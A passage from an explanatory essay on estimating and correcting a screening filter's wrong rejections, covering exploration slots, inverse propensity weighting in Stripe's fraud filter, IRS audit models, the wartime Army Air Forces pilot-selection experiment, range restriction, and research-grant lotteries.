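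If the filter gives useful reasons for its decisions, the judge can record a blind verdict first, then read the reasons and record a second one. The owner should keep both verdicts. A large difference between them means the judge missed something or was swayed by the filter's reasons. A third person who hasn't seen the filter's output can examine those items.

### Equal treatment

When the verdict is a real outcome, the people who handle the item can affect that outcome. If managers know that a new employee failed the usual screen, they may offer less training, and the employee's poor results will seem to justify the filter. Suppose 5% of rejected applicants would do well with normal support, but 40% of those fail because they get less support. The owner will measure an elusion of 3% instead of 5%. Extra help causes the opposite error, because some applicants will succeed who would have failed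 with normal support.

The owner should therefore give explored items the same budget, deadlines and instructions as ordinary ones, and check that the treatment was equal in practice. Si and colleagues assigned ideas at random within each topic and gave everyone the same instructions. Even so, people spent an average of 113 hours on the experts' ideas and 94 on the language model's, which may partly explain why the language model's ideas scored lower. Reviewers rated the two groups almost equally for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea, so unequal effort probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

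Missing outcomes need the same attention. Of the 66 people who agreed to carry out an idea, 23 didn't finish, though only one stopped because of the idea itself. If people had tended to abandon the weaker ideas, the remaining ones would have looked too good. An owner should record why any explored item lacks a verdict and calculate elusion twice, once counting all the missing items as deserving and once as undeserving.

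### Fixing the rule in advance

The owner also has to decide what counts as deserving before anyone sees the results. CDC's *Appendix A. False Negatives and False Negative Rates (FNRs)*, a review of studies of cervical smears, lists a laboratory that rechecked 3,477 negative slides. Its miss rate was 0.4% if only definite lesions counted and 2.4% if uncertain abnormalities counted too. Both thresholds have legitimate uses, but an owner who chooses between them after seeing the results can change the filter's apparent miss rate sixfold.

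CDC found published miss rates from less than 1% to 93%, partly because some studies reported elusion as if it were the miss rate, and others looked only at high-risk patients. The Virginia court avoided some of this confusion by writing the formula for recall into its order. It also told the parties to consider whether the missed documents were important or merely duplicates. This prevents a serious omission from being overlooked because recall is high, but it gives the parties more to argue about.

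A written rule has to cover the kinds of mistakes that occur. The food-ordering chatbot's AI judge could score only whether the chatbot understood the customer, kept to the brand's tone and personalized its answers. In 220 conversations, the judge wrote 114 notes about problems with the cart or the order confirmation, and 113 of those conversations got their low score under brand tone. None of them failed the quality gate, which caught only crashes and failures of a few fixed checks. A verdict form should therefore include an "other" category, and a person should read what judges write there.

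## Computing the filter's errors and correcting it

The owner now has outcomes for the items the filter accepted and for the few rejected items that got exploration slots. Adding the two together would misstate the filter's errors, because the data include nearly every accepted item but only a small fraction of the rejected ones.

Inverse propensity weighting, the method from the hiring study, corrects for this. A rejected item that had a 5% chance of a slot counts 1 / 0.05 = 20 times. This is right on average because such an item appears in the data 5% of the time, and 0.05 × 20 = 1. The owner has to know every item's propensity (its chance of appearing in the data), and none can be zero.

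### Stripe's fraud filter

In his 2018 talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Michael Manapat explained how the payments company Stripe used this method. Stripe's model scored each card payment for fraud risk, and the system blocked payments that scored above 50. When Stripe accepted a fraudulent payment, the cardholder usually disputed it, sometimes two months later. A blocked payment never led to a dispute, so Stripe couldn't tell whether it had been legitimate.

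This also made retraining difficult. A year later, Stripe trained a new model with the same features and the same amount of data, and it performed much worse. Manapat attributes this to the old model, which had changed the data by blocking payments. He thinks fraudsters had adapted too, but not enough to cause such a large drop.

Stripe's first solution was to release a random 5% of the payments it would have blocked. Manapat illustrates this with a million made-up payments.

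| | Legitimate | Fraudulent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 50 or less, all accepted | 890,000 | 10,000 | 900,000 |
| Score above 50, the 5% released | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Score above 50, estimate for all (× 20) | 20,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 |

The filter's precision, the share of payments above the line that are fraudulent, is 80%. Its recall, the share of all fraud that scores above the line, is 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%. Without the weights, recall would appear to be 4,000 out of 14,000, or 29%.

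These two figures describe how well the filter catches fraud. A wrong rejection here is a legitimate payment above the line. Elusion is therefore 20%, and the miss rate is 2.2% (20,000 of 910,000 legitimate payments). Releasing 5,000 payments would have given an elusion estimate accurate to within about one percentage point, but Stripe would have had to let 4,000 fraudulent payments through.

### Releasing fewer of the riskiest payments

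Stripe reduced this cost by lowering the chance of release as the score rises. A payment that scores 51 could easily be legitimate, while one that scores 100 is almost certainly fraudulent. Manapat argues that a company willing to lose $10,000 a month to fraud in order to learn should spend most of it near the cut-off. In his examples, a payment that scores 55 has a 30% chance of release and one that scores 65 has a 20% chance. At 100, the chance might be one in 1,000 or one in 10,000.

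For every payment, the system logs an identifier, the score, the propensity, what the filter would have done and what the system did. It has to record the propensity at the time, because the owner may be unable to reconstruct it after changing the cut-off or the release chances.

The method also assumes that releases are independent. A fraudster may try the same card ten times in a row, so Stripe had to treat the whole checkout session as one item and release or block all of it. Similarly, a journal could treat a paper and its resubmissions as one item.

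The log can also show how a different cut-off would perform. Manapat uses four observed payments.

| Score | Propensity | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | Legitimate |
| 45 | 1 | 1 | Fraudulent |
| Between 50 and 62 | 0.25 | 4 | Legitimate |
| 65 | 0.20 | 5 | Fraudulent |

With the cut-off at 50, the payments above it have a total weight of 9, of which 5 is fraud, so precision is 56%. All fraud has a total weight of 6, so recall is 83%. Raising the cut-off to 62 increases precision to 100% and leaves recall unchanged. Lowering it to 40 gives 60% precision and 100% recall. Four payments are far too few for a real decision, but the calculation is the same for millions.

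The owner could have tested the stricter cut-off of 40 without a reserve, because the filter already accepts everything between 40 and 50. Only the looser cut-off of 62 requires outcomes for payments that the filter would have blocked.

### Why small propensities cause trouble

Stripe tracked its precision and recall over the previous 90 days, and the estimates fluctuated because of a few payments with very low propensities. If Stripe releases one in 10,000 payments that score 100, each released payment counts 10,000 times, so the estimates change sharply when it enters or leaves the 90-day window.

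If the system decides on each release independently, a wrong rejection with propensity *p* adds (1 − *p*)/*p* to the variance of the estimated number of wrong rejections. With 20,000 wrong rejections, each with a propensity of 5%, the variance is 20,000 × 19 = 380,000, and the standard error is about 616. If 100 of them have a propensity of 0.01% instead, the standard error nearly doubles, to about 1,174.

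In about 99 periods out of 100, Stripe would release none of those 100 payments, and the estimate would look normal. In the other period, releasing just one of them would raise the estimated number of wrong rejections from about 20,000 to about 30,000.

Manapat suggests measuring the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means resampling the rows of the log with replacement, perhaps 1,000 times, and recalculating the estimate each time. This works well with enough data, but it can't account for a rare, heavily weighted payment that isn't in the log yet. Setting a minimum propensity is safer. In the example above, a minimum of 1% brings the standard error back down to about 623. The owner should also double-check the verdict on any heavily weighted item, since the weight multiplies the effect of a mistake.

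### What Stripe says now

Stripe has rebuilt its system since 2018. According to Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls*, the company is retiring the default rule that blocked payments based on their risk score. It now uses several models with automatic cut-offs, which can tighten temporarily when a merchant is under attack. Merchants can test a cut-off on their past payments, but the documentation doesn't mention random release. ByteByteGo's *How Stripe Detects Fraudulent Transactions Within 100 ms*, a newsletter article that draws on Stripe's public posts, reports that Stripe uses "proprietary techniques" to estimate what would have happened to blocked payments. These techniques may or may not still include random release.

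In Stripe's *How we built it*, written around 2023, an engineer says the system blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. Stripe's *Updates to Radar for LPMs and Billing coverage and pricing (October 2026)* reports that false positives have halved over three years. Stripe doesn't explain how it measured either figure.

The 0.1% is a miss rate, and elusion could still be high. The engineer also puts fraud at roughly one in 1,000 payments. A million payments would then include about 1,000 fraudulent ones and 999,000 legitimate ones, of which the system would wrongly block about 999. Even if it also blocked every fraudulent payment, about half of the payments it blocked would be legitimate.

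### Retraining with the same weights

The same weights can correct the training data. In Manapat's million payments, an unweighted training set would contain 905,000 payments, and 1.5% of them would be fraudulent, compared with 9% of the full million. Stripe therefore gave each released payment a weight of 20 in both training and testing the new model.

A flexible model with all the old model's information might not need weights, because it could learn the fraud rate for each kind of payment separately. Leaving out the weights is riskier if the new model lacks a feature that the old one used. Suppose 1,000 payments from one country scored low and 1,000 scored high, and the new model can't tell the two groups apart. If 1% of the low scorers and 80% of the high scorers are fraudulent, the true fraud rate is 40.5%. But the training data would contain all 1,000 low scorers and only 50 high scorers.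 About 50 of those 1,050 payments would be fraudulent, so an unweighted model would learn a rate of 4.8%. Counting each of the 50 high scorers 20 times restores the rate to 40.5%.

### Choosing a cut-off that lets enough through

The reserve's results can also help an employer or a medical trial choose a cut-off that puts enough qualified people on its shortlist. Wang, Joachims and Gomez Rodriguez (2022), in *Improving Screening Processes via Calibrated Subset Selection*, give a method for this. It requires a calibration sample of *n* people, drawn with equal chance from the whole population, whose qualifications are known. If each pool has *m* candidates and the shortlist should contain at least *k* qualified ones on average, the owner picks the highest cut-off that satisfies

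share of the sample that is qualified and passes ≥ *k*/*m* + √(ln(2/*α*) / 2*n*)

The last term is a safety margin for sampling error, and *α* is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. The margin covers all cut-offs at once, so the owner can try as many as she likes.

Suppose an employer wants 5 qualified people from each pool of 100, with *α* at 10%. With a sample of 10,000, at least 6.2% of the sample must be qualified and pass. With 1,000 the requirement is 8.9%, and with 300 it is 12.1%. If only 10% of the population is qualified, a sample of 300 will usually be too small to support any cut-off.

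Wang and colleagues tested the method on US census data, treating employed people as qualified. The shortlists contained enough qualified people even when the scores were noisy, because the method lengthened the lists to compensate. Three common approaches that don't guarantee enough qualified people shortlisted too few. Another version sets a separate cut-off for each group and lets through more people from groups with less data. This puts the burden of the uncertainty on the employer, who has longer lists to review.

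The guarantee applies to the average over many pools, so a particular shortlist can still have too few qualified people. It also assumes that the population doesn't change and that candidates don't game the scores.

A filter's accepted items can't serve as the calibration sample because they include nothing below the current cut-off. A reserve supplies the missing items. In Manapat's first example, Stripe could combine the 5,000 released payments with a random 5% of the accepted ones, giving it 50,000 payments that all had the same chance of selection.

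### Tax audits

Henderson and colleagues used the same weights in their simulation of the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), where one set of audits had to both recover money and measure the average underpayment. Their model predicted the underpayment from 500 items on each tax return, and riskier returns had a higher chance of an audit. Audit results came back a year later, as they often do in practice, and the researchers then retrained the model.

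They estimated the average by dividing each audited underpayment by that return's propensity, adding up the results and dividing by the total number of returns. (They also adjusted for how many taxpayers each return represented.) Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 returns look risky, and the agency audits 360 of those and 240 of the other 9,000. The propensities are then 36% and 2.7%. If risky returns underpay by $5,000 on average and the others by $500, the weighted estimate is the correct average, $950, while the plain average of the 600 audits is $3,200.

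The researchers could choose how strongly to favor risky returns. Another setting they tested recovered $1 million more over the simulation than the one already described, but it raised the standard deviation of the estimates from 24.5% to 31% of the true average. About 38% of the audits under either setting found less than $200 in unpaid tax, compared with 53% of fully random audits, so targeting also led to fewer audits of honest taxpayers.

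When the researchers chose 10% of audits at random, the model's predictions gave a more accurate estimate than the unbiased method, with a typical error of about 10%, counting both bias and random variation. The IRS still has good reason to prefer the unbiased method, because more audits reliably reduce its error, while a model's bias may persist and is hard to detect without a random sample. A filter's owner who only needs a rough figure might reasonably choose the model.

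The IRS has been slower to use audit results in its newer AI models. TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report from the Treasury's inspector general for taxes, examines models that look for unusual patterns in current returns. The IRS trained them without past audit results, and it had no ongoing process to check whether they worked better than the methods they replaced.

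TIGTA recommends using closed audits to refine the models. The IRS could stop flagging issues that repeatedly lead to no change in tax, and start flagging errors that examiners keep finding but the models miss. Finding these additional errors is a kind of targeted exploration, but it covers only returns already under audit. To find out what the models miss in other returns, the IRS also needs its random research audits, which it already uses to train an older selection model.

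The IRS agreed to use audit results if staffing allows. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, suggests that staffing may be the main obstacle. IRS officials told GAO that cuts to enforcement staff will mean fewer audits, and that the agency may then lack the data to train new models or retrain old ones when tax laws change. This is the officials' expectation, not a measured effect, but it follows directly from the models' reliance on audit data for training.

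### Deciding what to change

An overall elusion estimate shows how much is wrong with a filter but not what to fix, so the owner should also calculate elusion separately for different score ranges and recorded groups.

| Where wrong rejections are common | Change to consider |
|---|---|
| Just past the cut-off, but not further away | Move the cut-off |
| In one group, whatever the score | Add a missing feature or repair bad data for that group |
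| About equally at every rejected score | Retrain or replace the model, because its scores don't separate good rejected items from bad ones |
| Nowhere | Leave the filter alone |

Whether to move the cut-off depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. ByteByteGo gives the example of a food delivery company for which one fraudulent order cancels the profit from nearly 19 good ones. Such a company should accept a range of scores only if at least about 95% of the payments in it are legitimate. It should keep blocking a range in which 20% are legitimate, as in Manapat's example, even though it wrongly rejects the legitimate ones. A software company with high margins might accept a range with a much lower share of legitimate payments.

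A change to the filter can help overall and still harm some groups. According to ByteByteGo, before Stripe releases a new model, Stripe checks how the model would change the rates of blocked payments and false positives for each merchant as well as in total.

### False alarms from repeated checks

The owner should decide in advance what result will lead to a change and how often to check for it. If elusion stays the same and the owner tests for an increase every month at the 5% level, there is a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Testing ten groups every month would produce about six false alarms a year.

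The correction for repeated elusion tests works here too. With 12 tests a year, a level of 0.4% for each keeps the yearly chance of a false alarm to about 5%, but the stricter level makes real problems harder to detect. Alternatively, the owner can draw a fresh sample after an alarm and change the filter only if that sample also shows a problem. With both tests at 5%, the chance of a false confirmation is 0.25% a month, or about 3% a year.

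Overlapping periods can make weak evidence look strong. If Stripe recalculated its 90-day figures every day, one heavily weighted payment could produce 90 alarming results in a row. Using periods that don't overlap avoids this.

Comparing many options causes a similar error. Manapat points out that an owner can use one log to test any number of candidate models, while an ordinary A/B test compares only two. But if the owner tests 20 models, part of the apparent advantage of the best one is probably due to chance. The owner should check that model against outcomes from later slots before adopting it.

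### When to test again

The owner should start a new estimate after retraining the filter, moving the cut-off or changing the application form, and when there is a new source of applicants or the law changes.

The owner can watch for less obvious changes without collecting verdicts, by tracking the share of items the filter rejects and the distribution of their scores. But the meaning of a score can change while the distribution stays the same, and the owner needs verdicts from the uniform sample to detect that.

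A new sample may also differ from the old one by chance. If the owner found 3 wrong rejections in 300 slots before a change and 9 in 300 after it, the estimated elusion would have tripled. But if nothing had changed, 12 wrong rejections would still split at least this unevenly, in this direction, about 7% of the time. The owner should draw more slots before blaming the change.

### Protecting the reserve when work piles up

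When a backlog builds up, managers will be tempted to use exploration slots for ordinary cases, because those bring immediate results. A fixed minimum number of uniform slots, with its own budget, makes this harder. If the owner has to cut slots, the targeted ones should be cut first.

The owner should make any cut by lowering the propensity in the system and logging the new value. If reviewers quietly skip cases instead, the weights will be wrong. Suppose the system selects 5% of rejected items but reviewers finish only half of the selected items. Each finished item should count 40 times, but the logged propensity gives it a weight of 20. An estimate of 20,000 wrong rejections then falls to 10,000, and the filter seems to have improved. If reviewers skip the difficult cases, even a weight of 40 won't fix the estimate.

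A simple precaution is to shuffle the selected items and have reviewers work through them in order. If they run out of time, the items they finished are still a random sample, and the owner can calculate the correct weight from how many they completed.

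## What admission experiments and lotteries have shown

During the Second World War, the US Army Air Forces sent about 1,100 men to pilot training regardless of their scores on its selection tests, and so learned how many of the men it normally rejected could become pilots. Some research funders choose grant winners by lottery, but they draw only among applicants who have already passed a first screen, so their lotteries show much less about a filter's mistakes.

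### The Army Air Forces experiment

Before the war, pilot applicants needed two years of college, a physical examination and an interview with a flight surgeon. Wartime quotas were too large for that process, so the Army's psychologists built a two-stage filter. A written Qualifying Examination rejected between a quarter and a half of applicants, depending on the period. Those who passed took a longer set of written and apparatus tests, which gave each man a pilot aptitude score from 1 to 9, called a stanine.

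By 1943 the Army had records on thousands of trainees, and men with high scores clearly did better. But few low scorers had entered training. The psychologists had formulas for estimating how the other low scorers would have done. DuBois (1947), in *The Classification Program*, gives two reasons for wanting actual results anyway: the formulas rested on assumptions that nobody had fully checked, and laymen would find actual results more convincing than calculations.

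Flanagan (1948), in *The Aviation Psychology Program in the Army Air Forces*, recalls that some officers thought it unwise to run a study that might expose serious defects in a procedure that seemed to work. Others said that research should wait for peacetime, or that the tests had already proved their value. The Army approved the study in June 1943 because the tests were imperfect and improving them depended on this kind of check.

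About 40 examining boards around the country recruited the men. The boards accepted any applicant aged 18 to 27 who passed the physical examination, had no criminal record and agreed to skip a college course that normally came before flight training. Nothing suggests the men knew that the Army had waived its test standards for them, which is an ethical problem because the job was dangerous.

The recruits then joined ordinary classes. *Stanines*, an Army Air Forces booklet on the program's results, describes them as "mixed unrecognizably with the other cadets", which is a slight overstatement. Their service records carried a note about a special order and left out their aptitude scores, so an instructor could in principle have identified a member of the group. But he couldn't have told from the record whether the man was a strong or a weak candidate.

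This group included men from the whole range of scores, unlike a reserve of only rejected items, so the Army could use it to test any cut-off.

### Who graduated

The boards recruited 1,311 men, and 1,143 of them entered training. Most of the others dropped out for physical or administrative reasons, which barely changed the average test scores. Of those who entered, 265 (23%) qualified as pilots and 591 failed because they flew poorly.

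| Pilot aptitude score | Entered training | Graduated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 442 | 16 | 3.6% |
| 4 to 6 | 502 | 136 | 27% |
| 7 to 9 | 199 | 113 | 57% |

None of the roughly 150 men who scored 1 graduated, so their true success rate was probably below 2%.

The biserial correlation between aptitude score and success was 0.66, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A biserial correlation treats passing and failing as the two sides of a cutoff on a continuous range of skill. DuBois calculated that the best possible reweighting of the same tests would have raised the correlation only to 0.69, and part of that gain would have come from fitting chance patterns in the sample.

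The written examination was a weaker predictor, with a correlation of about 0.50. Flanagan reports that 46 of the 405 men who had failed it graduated (11%). DuBois, who counts almost everyone recruited, reports that 45 of the 520 who had failed it graduated (9%), compared with 211 of the 751 who had passed (28%).

Flanagan's count of 405 trainees who had failed the examination looks too low. He also writes that 42% of the recruits had failed, which would be about 480 of the 1,143 who entered training. DuBois lists 738 recruits with passing scores, and 1,143 minus 738 is 405, so Flanagan may have subtracted a count of all recruits from a count of trainees. With 480 as the base, the graduation rate would be just under 10%. Either base supports the conclusion that about one in ten of the men this examination rejected could have become pilots.

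### What the wrong rejections cost

The experiment largely supported the filter, and it also measured the filter's wrong rejections. The next table shows the results of applying different minimum scores to the 1,143 men, where everyone who graduated counts as deserving.

| Minimum score | Men rejected | Elusion | Miss rate | Applicants needed per 100 pilots | Training places needed per 100 pilots |
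|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 0% | 431 | 431 |
| 4 | 442 | 3.6% | 6% | 459 | 282 |
| 7 | 944 | 16% | 57% | 1,012 | 176 |

For every 100 pilots, a minimum of 4 saves 149 training places and requires only 28 more applicants. Raising the minimum from 4 to 7 saves another 106 places but requires 553 more applicants, and the filter then rejects more than half of the men who could have graduated.

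The Army required a score of 7 from late 1944. By then it had more candidates than it could train, so it could tolerate a high miss rate. With fewer applicants, the same filter would have been a bad choice even with the same correlation, so the Army could not have chosen the cut-off from the correlation alone.

During the war, the Army rejected nearly 100,000 physically qualified men because of low aptitude scores. If they resembled the men in the experiment, between 4,000 and 16,000 of them could have qualified as pilots. The range is wide because the minimum score changed several times.

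The experimental group was small, equal to about 0.6% of the more than 185,000 men the Army tracked who entered primary flight training. The experiment still used many training places for a test, since 426 of the 442 men with the lowest scores did not become pilots.

The men also had 20 aircraft accidents. Those who scored 7 to 9 had five accidents, and 113 of them graduated. Lower-scoring men had 15 accidents, and 152 graduated. If both groups had the same risk per graduate, the higher scorers would have had five or fewer of the 20 accidents about 8% of the time by chance. The comparison also ignores the many lower-scoring men who flew for months before failing and could have had accidents in that time.

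Four of the accidents were fatal, and all four involved men with pilot scores below 7 (4, 5, 6 and 6). None of these men came from the group that the filter was most clearly right to reject, and three would have met the minimum of 5 that the Army used in November 1943. Three of the men were breaking flying rules at the time. Four deaths are too few to show that the tests could have prevented such accidents.

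### The 31 men the tests got wrong

The psychologists then tried to learn from individual prediction errors. They picked 15 men who had scored 8 or 9 but failed, and 16 who had scored 2 or 3 but graduated. One officer spent about three months visiting flying schools, reading records and interviewing each man. The aim was to turn his findings into a new test.

He concluded that the unexpected graduates were determined and emotionally mature, and that many of the unexpected failures were not. He already knew who had graduated, so this judgment is weak evidence. The Army's standard interview, which was meant to detect the same qualities, had given an unsatisfactory rating to only one of the 15 men who failed but to four of the 16 who graduated.

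Age and marriage, which were more objective measures, also proved misleading. Twelve of the 15 failures were 23 or older, compared with two of the 16 graduates, and eight of the failures had been married, compared with two of the graduates. But neither age nor marriage mattered when the psychologists checked men with scores in between. Flanagan reports that the study produced no usable idea for a new test.

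This may be partly because the outcomes were noisy. Poor or unsympathetic instructors seem to have contributed to about a third of the failures, and unusually good or considerate ones to about two-thirds of the surprising successes. No test given before training could predict which instructor a man would get. Flanagan therefore thought that the Army needed to improve its teaching and grading before it could improve the tests much further. An owner who finds a few wrong rejections should check whether the verdicts depended on who handled the items before adding a feature to the filter.

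Graduation was also only a stand-in for the real aim, performance in combat. The Army later compared test scores with bombing errors, victories and ratings of pilots at the front, and found only weak relationships. Combat results depended heavily on weather, equipment and the enemy, and the Army could measure only men who had passed every earlier screen.

### Range restriction

That last difficulty is called range restriction. When an analyst sees outcomes only for high scorers, the correlation between score and outcome shrinks, even if the test works well across all applicants.

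Thorndike's *Problems and Techniques* (1947) shows how large the effect can be. These Army Air Forces figures cover the first two stages of training. The right-hand column includes only the men who met the standards in force at the end of the war, about 13% of the group.

| Test | Correlation with success, all men | Correlation, men who met the late-war standards |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot aptitude score | 0.64 | 0.18 |
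| Instrument comprehension | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| General information | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Mechanical principles | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Complex coordination | 0.40 | −0.03 |

An analyst who saw only the right-hand column would probably conclude that the aptitude score was nearly useless, and might drop the mechanical and coordination tests.

The correlations fell for two reasons. Men who all scored between 7 and 9 differed little in measured aptitude, so most of the differences in their results came from other things. Also, a man who did badly on the mechanical test could reach a 7 only by doing very well on other tests, and that strength offset the worse results that a poor mechanical score would normally predict.

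Less severe selection lowers correlations less. When Flanagan's team left out only the men who had failed the written examination, the correlation for the aptitude score fell by 0.05.

The lenders described earlier had the opposite problem, because data from accepted borrowers made their models look better than they were. An owner who sees only accepted items can't assume the error is in a particular direction.

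A standard formula tries to undo range restriction:

*R* = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

Here *r* is the correlation among the selected people, *u* is the standard deviation of everyone's scores divided by that of the selected people's scores, and *R* is the estimated correlation for everyone. The formula assumes a straight-line relationship with the same scatter at every score.

If the full group's scores were 2.5 times as spread out as those of the qualified men, the formula would correct an *r* of 0.18 to 0.42, well below the actual 0.64. But only about 135 men were qualified, and in a group that small *r* could easily have been 0.30 by chance, which would have given 0.62. Because the correction magnifies sampling error in *r*, it is a poor substitute for even a modest number of low scorers with known outcomes.

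If some items bypass a filter for unrelated reasons, its owner can get such outcomes without an experiment by scoring those items and waiting for the results. Cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point could choose pilot training without meeting any minimum score. In 1944 the psychologists tested a class of them anyway, months before they started to fly. Among more than 350 who entered primary training, 30% failed, compared with 22% of those who scored 6 or more. West Point had already chosen its cadets by its own standards, though, so this group included few of the weakest candidates.

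### Lotteries for research grants

Several research funders now use partial lotteries, in which reviewers judge the proposals first and chance decides among some of them. The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences in the UK, has used one for its small grants since 2022. Its Fellows check each application against a quality threshold. About 60% pass, and the Academy picks the winners at random from those.

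The British Academy chose partial randomisation because it is simple and transparent, reduces assessors' work and leaves less room for unconscious bias, according to its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). The Academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because grants last up to two years and the first three years were too short to show research outcomes. Its *Annual Report 25 26* confirms that the scheme is still running.

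So far the evidence is mostly about applicants. After the British Academy switched to partial randomisation, their number rose by about 70%, from around 600 a round to more than 1,100. Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage went from 13% of applications to 19%, and from 11% of awards to 17%. Both shares rose by six percentage points, so most of the change in awards probably came from the change in who applied. Thomas, Barnett and Emond, in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change…*, also find a disproportionate rise in Asian and British Asian applicants. These figures don't show how biased the old reviews were. Fellows still decide who enters the draw, so they could favor some applicants at that stage, even though the draw itself can't.

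Applicants may also find it easier to accept losing a lottery. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reports that the Academy's chief executive saw greater acceptance among those rejected.

The saving in work is uncertain. With 1,100 applications instead of 600, assessors save time overall only if each threshold check takes less than about 55% as long as a full review did.

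These may all be good reasons to hold a lottery, but none requires the funder to learn anything about its reviewers. To do so, the funder would have to track what happens to the proposals and compare the results with the reviewers' opinions.

An older lottery in New Zealand did lead to a follow-up. In 2013 the country's Health Research Council began drawing winners at random from a shortlist chosen by peer review. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, followed 88 researchers who had won or lost, for an average of 3.8 years. Because the winners were random, comparing the two groups gives a fair estimate of how a grant affects a researcher's output. The comparison can't show whether reviewers left the wrong people off the shortlist, because it includes only researchers who made it.

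### Why a draw among near-equals teaches little

The pilot data can be used to test this point. Suppose the Army had drawn lots among men who scored 7 or more and trained only the winners. It would have learned that about 57% of such men graduate and seen a correlation of roughly 0.18 between score and success. It might then have decided that the tests barely mattered. It would have learned nothing about the 944 men with lower scores, of whom 152 could have become pilots and 792 could not.

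A funder can make the same mistake. If reviewers' scores hardly predict which funded projects succeed, that may only mean that the funded proposals were all similar in quality. This result supports a lottery among those proposals, but it is weak evidence that reviewers can't tell a good proposal from a bad one, and so a weak argument for a lottery among all applicants.

Following the losers of a draw doesn't fill this gap either. If a third of them found money elsewhere and did excellent work, that would show that good projects lost the draw, which everybody expected because there were more acceptable proposals than grants. The reviewers made no mistake about those projects, because they had judged them worth funding.

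To measure mistakes at the threshold, a funder has to support some proposals that fall below it. In a British Academy round with 1,100 applications, about 440 fail the quality check. Filling 30 exploration slots at random from these, at £10,000 each, would cost £300,000. If none of the 30 projects met a standard of success fixed in advance, elusion (the share of rejected proposals that would have met the standard) would probably be below 10%. There could still be around 40 wrongly rejected proposals a round. Pooling three rounds, again with no successes, would lower the limit to about 3%.

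The funder would need to have these projects judged blind, and by a stricter standard than whether the researcher published something, because most funded researchers will publish. Even if a few of the 30 succeeded, the Academy might reasonably keep its threshold, just as the Army kept a filter that rejected thousands of potential pilots. There are far more acceptable proposals than grants, so lowering the threshold would add proposals to the lottery without funding any more research.

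## How applicants respond and who bears the risk

The British Academy's lottery attracted many more applicants. Reserving exploration slots can also attract extra submissions, because each slot gives people with weak items a reason to send them in. When a filter looks for wrongdoing, random checks have the opposite effect, because cheats want to avoid them.

### When a hopeless submission pays

A submission that can't get past the filter is still worth making if

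chance of a slot × value of the prize > cost of submitting

Suppose AI cuts the cost of producing a submission to $1, and admission is worth $10,000 to the submitter even if the item later fails. Sending a bad submission is then profitable on average if its chance of admission is above 1 in 10,000. If each submission cost $100, the chance would have to be above 1 in 100.

Suppose the owner fills 10 slots at random from the rejected items, and each slot is worth $10,000 to an applicant. The chance of getting a slot falls as submissions arrive, so submissions that cost $1 each stop being profitable at 100,000 rejected items. If they cost $100 each, the limit is 1,000. A reserve set as a percentage of rejections has no such limit. If the owner admits 1% of rejected items however many there are, each $1 submission has an expected value of $100.

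A flood of junk applications also ruins the measurement. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, the filter turned away 900 people, 45 of whom deserved to pass. If junk raises the number of rejections to 100,000, the chance that any of the 10 slots goes to one of those 900 people is only about 9%. Elusion falls from 5% to 0.045%, so the filter appears to have improved, even though it still turns away the same 45 people and has the same 36% miss rate.

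Real floods would usually be smaller, because many people don't know the odds or don't want their names on junk. But funders are already getting more applications. The European Research Council received 7,710 applications for its latest early-career grants, 60% more than the year before, and The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026) reports that the council expects to fund about one in 20. AI is probably not the only cause. Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%* (2026) notes that the council also widened eligibility from researchers two to seven years past their PhD to anyone within ten years of it. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, describes a similar mix of causes at UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, where tight budgets have also left researchers with fewer grants to apply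 for.

### Fees, caps and drawing by person

The US lottery for H-1B visas, which let employers hire skilled foreign workers, had a flood of this kind. The government used to draw registrations rather than people, and several employers could each register the same person for $10. It selected about a quarter of registrations for fiscal year 2024, so someone with five would have had about a 76% chance of being selected at least once. According to *H-1B Electronic Registration Process* (2026), a page from USCIS, which runs the lottery, registrations for people entered more than once rose from 28,125 for fiscal year 2021 to 408,891 for fiscal year 2024.

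USCIS then began running the lottery by person instead of by registration, and the number of these multiple entries fell to 47,314 for 2025 and 7,828 for 2026. The agency also attributes the drop to its fraud investigations. National Law Review's *USCIS Data Shows Drop in H-1B Registrations This Year* reports that the number of different people entered hardly changed in the first year, so the new rule removed duplicates without driving people away.

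The fee didn't rise to $215 until 2026, so it can't explain the first and largest drop. In 2026, the number of people entered fell from about 442,000 to 339,000. The law firm Adams and Reese, in *Analyzing the FY 2027 Lottery Data*, credits the fee with making employers more selective, but a weaker job market could have had the same effect.

The table applies four remedies to the example with 10 slots, a $10,000 prize and $1 submissions.

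| Remedy | Effect on the flood | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| $99 fee | Stops at 1,000 submissions instead of 100,000 | Keeps out people who are poor or doubt their chances |
| Cap of five items per person | 100,000 submissions would take 20,000 people | Limits honest, prolific people and encourages false names |
| Slot buys a review, not the prize | Stops at 1,000 if reviewers wrongly pass 1% of hopeless items | The owner gets an opinion instead of a real outcome |
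| One draw per person | Extra submissions gain nothing | Encourages false names and changes the weights |

A review slot works because a hopeless item will probably fail review. If reviewers wrongly pass 1% of such items, a slot is worth $100 to the submitter instead of $10,000. Review is usually the best remedy when a reviewer can judge the item well.

Caps and draws by person both depend on checking identity. USCIS requires a passport number or similar document for each person, but many filters can't. Caps are becoming more common anyway. Jones (2026) reports in *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?* that arXiv, the largest preprint server, has decided to limit how many preprints each person can submit.

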